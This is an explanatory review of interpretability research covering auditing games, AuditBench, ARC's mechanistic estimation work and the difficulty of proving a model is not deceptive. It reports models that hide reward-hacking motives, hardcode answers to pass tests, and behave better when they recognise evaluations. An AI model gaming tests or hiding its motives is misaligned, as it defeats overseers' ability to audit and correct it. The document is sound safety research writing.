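Zhong and colleagues warn that many earlier studies gave white-box tools credit without checking whether asking the model would have worked. They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

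greatest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the amount of information, in nats, that the tool's output adds to what the investigator can learn about the model's next decision from the new input, the examples and the model's explanation. If the output adds nothing, I is 0 and so is the gain. If I is 0.005, the gain can't exceed √0.0025, or 5 percentage points.

To explain the results, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores from each tool for five of the facts in one scenario. With relevance patching, about 56 per cent of the variation in scores was explained by whether the rule used the fact. With the logit lens, this explained only 2 per cent, while 47 per cent was explained by which fact it was. The logit lens was therefore mostly picking up what the input was about, which the agent could already see.

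The accuracy figures understate how well relevance patching identified the relevant facts. Without explanation training, it raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. But identifying the risk score as relevant does not reveal that the threshold is 70.

The gains may partly reflect how poorly the agent analysed the ten examples. A simple program with no access to the model's internals searched for decision trees that fitted the examples and combined the trees' predictions by vote. It scored 77.1 per cent without explanation training and 78.5 per cent with false explanations, where it nearly matched relevance patching. The program had the advantage of knowing what form the rule took, but its success still shows that the examples contained information the agent had missed.

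### Finding a hidden motive

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a secret and test whether an investigator can discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide this. Anthropic's examples of the resulting behaviour include putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

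Auditors with a natural-language autoencoder could succeed without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders did not help. When auditors could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching was enough and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing. The natural-language autoencoder mainly helped auditors connect the odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not help them find significantly more of these behaviours.

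This success may not come entirely from reading activations. The verbaliser, the part that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out this hidden knowledge. A useful control would be to give activations from an ordinary version of Haiku to the same verbaliser. If its descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the information would be coming from its weights. The auditor would still have learned something true about the model, but by a method closer to skilful questioning than to reading activations.

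#### A larger comparison

One audited model can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

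With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second model write many passages of plain text for the audited model to continue. The next two tools also used a second model to write varied inputs, and none of the three needed access to activations.

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the audited models had been trained. Among models given the weaker training against confessing, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those trained on documents, but made little difference for those trained on conversations. Among models given the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones.

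One group of models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. On the easiest of these, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15, so comparing the white-box tools only with chat could easily give the wrong impression.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator can have useful evidence and still fail. One audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigator features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent because it made models admit to faults they didn't have. The investigator was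 Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the tools.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for internal methods in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested whether knowing the mechanism behind a model's correct answers helps to predict its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to decide whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier research had found that a model does this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results. Llama was right 96 per cent of the time on familiar prompts and 91 per cent when the experimenters changed the currency format.

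Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has correctly worked out an intermediate result on a new input:

1. Use familiar inputs to find the part of the activations that carries the result, such as whether the price is below the upper limit.
2. Run the model on the new input and save that part.
3. Insert it into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
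4. Check how often the model gives the answer that the mechanism predicts. The more often it does, the more likely it is that the model answered the new input correctly.

With the changed currency format, counterfactual simulation achieved an AUC of 0.856 in predicting whether the model was right, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence and 0.627 for an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt. The probe had scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, so it had evidently learned something that correlated with correct answers only in the familiar format. Across ten kinds of change, counterfactual simulation did best on eight, and its average AUC was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods.

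Counterfactual simulation depends on knowing the mechanism. Researchers knew little about how the model found its answers to familiar questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects. On those questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810.

Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with a capable reader of the transcript. In the price task, anyone who can compare three numbers can tell whether the answer is right. Their result is good evidence that the parts a model uses are a more reliable guide to its mistakes than parts that only correlate with them, but it doesn't show that internal evidence adds anything to reading the transcript.

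Predicting failures is harder when nobody knows the mechanism. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad maths problem will also solve altered versions of it. In early trials on one model, a probe was right 58 per cent of the time (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time (±10 points). Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the probe may be hardly better than chance. The paper also cites Li and others (2025), who looked for signs of generalisation in attention patterns.

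### Why the results differ

| Study | Question | How the researchers knew the answer | Baseline | Gain from internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Will this edit change the behaviour? | They ran the edit | The same predictor with only the transcript | None |
| Zhong and colleagues | What will the model decide next? | They ran the model | An agent with ten examples | 3 to 5 points from gradient-based methods, nothing reliable from the others |
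| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | What motive lies behind the odd behaviour? | Researchers had trained it in | The same auditor without the autoencoder | Success without training data, but no gain over searching the pretraining data |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | What is the hidden behaviour? | They had trained it in | Ordinary chat | From +6.7 to −3.8 points on average, depending on the training |
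| Huang and colleagues | Is the answer right on unfamiliar inputs? | The tasks have known answers | The model's confidence and ordinary probes | 13.84% higher average AUC |

Much of the difference comes from where the cause is. Karvonen and colleagues looked for a feature of the prompt, which a reader of the transcript can see too. In an auditing game, the secret is in the model's weights, and a tool may expose it by finding a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward-model biases when the user asked for an omelette recipe. Ordinary behaviour seldom leaves such an obvious sign. Training a model on one narrow secret may also make the secret easier to detect than a goal that developed during normal training.

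The methods also provide different kinds of evidence. Sparse autoencoders only describe the current activations, and they did not improve prediction in either of the first two studies. The more successful methods measure the effect of a change. Gradients estimate the effect of a tiny change to the input, and counterfactual simulation moves part of an activation from one run to another. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded interventions, so their result is compatible with the gains the other two studies report.

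According to a commentary published with the forum post about CHIVE, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the test was fair and the result is a reason to think less of the tools. But the commentary adds that the tools will probably be most useful where black-box methods are hard to apply. For example, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested, without writing this down. Investigators would ideally make the test more realistic and see whether the model still holds back, but it is very difficult to stage a convincing opportunity to kill someone. Or a model might knowingly give an answer whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice. The identical denials in the FIBS study are a simpler case in which the text contains no evidence for a reader to use.

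A reader of the post suggested that some behaviours may be habits learned from patterns in the training data, with little internal processing for a tool to detect. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to write a story about two television shows from a list of 14. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's popularity as the reason in its chain of thought. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

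## Standards for saying a model is understood

To explain one output, we only have to find what produced it. We can explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "95" by tracing how it added 36 and 59, but we learn little about how it translates a poem or whether it would mislead a customer. An understanding of the model has to cover many outputs, including ones nobody has seen yet.

Understanding a model comes in degrees. A researcher can know one circuit in detail and have only a rough idea of the rest. People who say they understand a model may mean that they can predict it, change it, describe it briefly, or work out from its weights how well it performs. A model can meet some of these standards and fail others.

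### Predicting new behaviour

The first standard is that we understand a model to the extent that we can predict what it will do in new situations. This applies counterfactual simulatability to the whole model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends testing any claimed insight with a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, researchers proposed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it normally refuses, and it does.

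People can predict a model without understanding it. If we run a second copy of the model, we can find the probability of every output, but we learn nothing about how either copy works. In the CHIVE study, AI models given only a transcript predicted the effects of edits fairly well.

### Changing behaviour as intended

Engineers often show that they understand a machine by repairing it. Experimenters met this standard on a small scale when they changed a model's answer about a number of legs from "8" to "6" by replacing "spider" with "ant".

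Researchers can make much larger changes with much less understanding. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Google DeepMind cites this as a success that needed only a "highly incomplete understanding" of the model. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

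People can correct a fault in a model without a theory of its cause. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that improved a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The agents reduced all ten of the faults they worked on, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to larger models. The agents had to find out which training worked, but they did not have to explain why it worked.

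A change to a model can also look successful when it isn't. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and the model then does badly on questions about the subject. But Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the test scores would not know that the knowledge might be recoverable.

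### Giving a short account that a person can grasp

Some small networks have short explanations. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Some networks trained on this task represent each number as an angle and add the angles, a method called the Clock algorithm. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, other networks trained on it use a less intuitive method called the Pizza algorithm, and some use more complicated ones. A correct short explanation of one network can therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

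A short account may also leave out too much. The three-step description of an induction head is easy to learn and correct for some heads, but many heads that pass the usual test also do other things. We also can't rely on the feeling of having understood something. Cammarata describes feeling able to "mostly understand" a non-trivial network for the first time with the improved version of the image model InceptionV1. The labels for its neurons may well justify that feeling, but a plausible false explanation can produce it too.

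### Deriving performance from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, uses a stricter standard. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it does its task. According to ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), an explanation of a trained model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the model's structure, whereas the usual method is to run the model on a sample of inputs and take the average. For simplicity, ARC's examples use accuracy instead of loss.

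*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difference with an example like this one. Suppose a program has about a million possible inputs, and a rough argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. We try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1, because we would assume that the untested inputs behave like the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to about 0.0001, or 100 in a million, because nothing we know about the program's structure connects the tested inputs with the rest. If the program does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, and the mechanistic estimate can't reach 1 until someone supplies that reason.

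#### A network with ten weights

AlgZoo is a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The family that ARC has studied most finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7, the correct answer is the third position.

Each network reads the list one number at a time and keeps a hidden state, which is a short list of numbers that it updates at each step:

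new state = ReLU(A × old state + B × next number)

scores = C × final state

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and A, B and C are tables of weights. The network chooses the position with the highest score. If the state has d numbers and the list has n, the network has d² + d + nd weights. The smallest network ARC analysed has d = 2 and n = 2, so it has ten weights.

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the trained network allowed it to construct a perfect version by hand. Call the numbers in the list x and y, and the two numbers in the state p and q:

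| Step | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| After reading x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) |
| After reading y | ReLU(y − x) | ReLU(x − y) |

The score for the first position is p − q, which equals y − x, and the score for the second is x − y. So the network chooses the first position exactly when x is smaller. For the list 3, 5, the state is first (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

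The trained network does nearly the same thing. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form ax − by, where a and b are positive and their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four of the regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, the answer is reliable only if a and b are almost equal, which they are, to within about 1 part in 2,048.

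This small mismatch tilts the boundary between the network's two answers by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. The network is therefore wrong only for inputs in two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin. ARC draws the inputs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle:

error rate ≈ 2 × (½ × 1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

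The calculated rate is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, while an equally precise estimate from sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

#### Counting the surprise

To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses surprise accounting. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 has 11. ARC adds the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on to any surprise that remains about the accuracy once we know those facts:

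| Fact about the ten-weight network | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 bits |
| Whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 bits |
| Which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
| a and b agree to within 1 part in 2,048 in the other two regions | 22 bits |
| The accuracy, given all of the above | about 0 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

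ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks, for instance, is 10 bits. The idea is that training made the network unusual by a certain amount, and a full explanation shouldn't rely on more coincidences than that. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation in this case, but did not measure the optimisation directly.

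This standard rules out explanations that only restate the result. For example, explaining the network's accuracy by listing its correct answers to a million two-choice questions would add one bit of surprise per answer, or a million bits in total.

#### Matching sampling at the same cost

ARC now concentrates on a standard that it considers easier to meet and more useful, which is to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. If we estimate a network's accuracy p by running it on N random inputs, then

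mean squared error = p(1 − p) ÷ N

If a network's accuracy is 95.3 per cent, estimating it from 10,000 runs gives a mean squared error of 0.953 × 0.047 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0000045. The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method that uses as much computing as those runs must estimate the accuracy at least as closely.

ARC conjectures that this is always possible, given an explanation not much longer than the network's list of weights, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Someone could cheat by writing the answer into the explanation, so the full version of the principle requires good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network. For AlgZoo, ARC suggests testing a method on many slightly altered copies of a network, because a single estimate could be right by luck.

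#### From 32 weights to 432

The next network ARC analysed has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. It has too many regions for ARC to consider checking each one an adequate explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to handle several at once. Their estimate roughly matched the one from sampling. As of January 2026, this was the largest network that ARC thought it "more-or-less" fully understood.

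The largest model the researchers had seriously tried to understand has 432 weights. It picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Five of its 16 hidden neurons carry out a recognisable calculation, together tracking the largest number so far and what the largest would be if one of the most recent numbers were left out. This is a sensible approach because the second-largest number becomes the largest when the largest is left out. In the list 4, 9, 7, for example, the largest number is still 9 without the 4 or the 7, but without the 9 it is 7.

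ARC used the idea of leaving out one number at a time to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to them. The remaining 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected, and small errors in the approximations matter more as the neurons get more complicated. The idea is easy to grasp, but it isn't enough to explain why the trained network is right 95.3 per cent of the time instead of 80 or 99.

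ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network and said it would regard success on most of its larger models as a major breakthrough. Nobody seems to have published a solution by early December 2026. Keane, an outside researcher, sorted the neurons of what appears to be the same network into types such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", but acknowledged that this account was incomplete.

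#### Progress on random networks

Most of the progress since then has been on networks and other problems with random weights. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes a method for simple, untrained feed-forward networks. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's statistics from those of the previous layer. For a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, for example, we can calculate that the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without trying any inputs. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares it to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, handling what a network learns in training, to be much harder.

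*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to several other problems, none of which has learned weights. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks, starting with networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. According to the contestant jamesrahenry, cleverer forms of sampling were still the best approach in the first phase.

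ARC had also hoped that mechanistic estimates could always do strictly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports several problems where they can, and a counterexample to the general claim. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample. It does not refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

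The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) acknowledges the gap between random and trained networks. A method for trained networks would have to identify the structure that training adds and use it to improve the estimate. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and the essay says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

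Even an accurate estimate of a network's average output may not amount to understanding the network in the ordinary sense. An untrained network has learned nothing, so calculating its average output reveals no skill or reason in it. An average also covers only the input distribution we chose. A proof that a network finds the second-largest of ten Gaussian numbers doesn't show what it does with numbers from another distribution.

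### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC is looking for explanations that an algorithm could use to estimate whatever we want to know about a network. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language, which could be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible, so it does not expect people to understand it.

The explanation ARC is looking for could be useful even if it is as unreadable as the model's weights. The weights already describe the model completely and faithfully, but to get an answer from them we have to run the model, and each run covers only one input. If ARC succeeds, the explanation would let us estimate how the model behaves over a whole distribution of inputs, including failures too rare to turn up in any test.

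A mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true because a program has checked a proof too long to read, and still not know *why* it is true. Similarly, an engineer with one of ARC's explanations could know how often the model fails, and understand why the estimating algorithm is reliable, without having any idea how the model works. It seems reasonable to call this knowledge about the model but not understanding of it. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

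Whether an explanation of a model needs to be readable by people depends on its purpose. An unreadable explanation may be enough to estimate a risk. It would be little use to someone who wants to know whether a model refused their loan application for a fair reason, because they need to assess the reason themselves.

### Complete understanding or useful results

The ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability is to reverse-engineer a network completely. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). They hoped that it might eventually help people anticipate the safety problems of future models.

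#### Why two large teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up this aim as its main goal in 2025. It had found progress disappointing, in its own work and elsewhere, and thought nearly complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made the results hard to interpret. Newer models also wrote long chains of thought and used tools, so researchers had much more to explain than a single pass through the layers.

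The team now starts with a practical problem, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and tries the simplest methods first. It regrets spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because it could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, which turned out to be mostly false. The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

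Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. It had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey says the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But the two teams emphasised different reasons. Google DeepMind had been impressed by how much it could learn from prompts and written reasoning, and cited the shutdown experiments as an example. A year later, Anthropic was worried that written reasoning was becoming less informative, which made usable methods for examining models' internals more urgent.

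#### Replies from the ambitious side

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal essay by an OpenAI researcher, argues that a deeper understanding is worth waiting for. Programmers can look for a fault by printing a few values at a time, but as soon as they use a debugger, which lets them inspect everything, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Researchers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

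The essay also disputes that progress has stalled. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence, with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A recent method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its circuits come from models that researchers trained to have few connections. The essay acknowledges this and also that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

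One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. A weaker standard would require only that a person be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would still need to know the rest of the model, to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that made the answer wrong. The reader saw little difference between the ambitious aim and the pragmatic one if answers need only be more reliable than those from other methods.

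*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that pragmatic researchers compare internal and black-box methods on the same short-term tasks, even though internal methods take more work. Research therefore survives if it improves the scores, whether or not it produces any understanding. This is a real danger, but the tasks don't have to be so narrow. In an auditing game, for example, the investigator succeeds by finding out something true about the model.

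Some defenders also reject the claim that interpretability has had few practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model, and that other findings improved image models. Because these benefits all came from partial understanding, they are a better argument for basic research than for the feasibility of complete reverse-engineering.

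The evidence does not show which approach will do more for safety. Google DeepMind calls the ambitious aim "one bet among several" and does not want everyone to abandon it. Recent work on neurons makes the aim look less hopeless than it did in 2025, although labelling a model's neurons falls far short of explaining what they do together. AlgZoo is the strongest evidence of how much work remains, since researchers who can interpret much of a 432-weight network still can't derive its accuracy.

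### Why it is hard to prove that deception is absent

Nanda now rejects an argument that he once found convincing and that led many people to hope interpretability could be used to certify a model as honest. The argument is that a deceptive model can output whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its own activations seems much harder. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

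Nanda accepts that behavioural tests can't prove the absence of deception. But he thinks people who make this objection often fail to apply the same standard to internal methods:

1. To prove that a model is not deceptive, investigators have to show that nothing in it would produce deception in any relevant situation.
2. Internal methods describe a model only approximately and leave part of it unexplained.
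3. The mechanism for deception could be in the unexplained part, or could arise from parts that look harmless separately.
4. So if investigators look for deception and find none, they may have missed it.

Investigators who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. If the reduced model still worked well, this would be a good solution, provided "understood" meant that every detail was accounted for. In practice, a correctly labelled part can carry other information in the exact size of its activation, and thousands of individually sensible parts may combine in ways nobody foresaw. Current explanations also fall far short of 99.9 per cent.

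Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone scrambled a model's weights in this way, inspecting them would reveal no more than testing the model. We have no reason to think that ordinary training does this, but the possibility suggests that no practical method that starts from the finished weights could work for every network. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, recording the network's structure as it forms, and hopes this would require about as much computation as the training itself.

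ARC's approach replaces proof with an estimate of how often a model will fail. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical program that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each condition has a probability of one in a million, and we know from the model's structure that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We could estimate the three probabilities separately from about three million samples, but we would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe a catastrophe.

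The result depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. In a deceptive model especially, apparently separate parts might work together, so the explanation would have to show that they don't. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommends a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, to readers who want to understand the objections. The posts cover the obstacles to finding such explanations and estimating such small probabilities.

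Nanda concludes that developers should combine imperfect methods. If a behavioural test and an internal test each miss one deceptive model in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss only one in a hundred. Combining them helps much less if the deceptive models that get past one test also tend to get past the other. So an internal method can be valuable even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural one, as long as it makes different mistakes.

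### Which standard suits which purpose

Someone fixing a fault mainly needs the behaviour to change as intended. Developers can reasonably use a steering vector or new training data that they don't fully understand, as long as they test the result on new inputs and look for side effects. The unlearning results suggest that they should also test whether the old behaviour can be brought back. Explaining the cause becomes more important if the fault keeps returning in other forms.

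To explain an incident, investigators need a short account that others can follow and check. Lindsey lists clear public communication as one reason for Anthropic's work on such investigations. The account should also predict what the model would have done without the supposed cause. It doesn't have to cover the rest of the model. Because several accounts may fit the same evidence, investigators should say which alternatives they have ruled out and how.

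Vouching for a model is much more demanding because it is a claim about situations that have not occurred yet. Good predictions on ordinary prompts are not enough if the model might behave differently when the stakes are high. An accurate estimate of its average loss is also insufficient, since one disastrous reply in a million would hardly change the average. A reliable mechanistic estimate of rare failures would be the right kind of evidence, but nobody can produce one for a language model.

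For now, developers can vouch only for which situations they tested, how realistic the tests were, what the internal readings showed and how they checked those readings by other methods. A statement that Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the tests would have been true, but seriously misleading if it left out what the model did when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.
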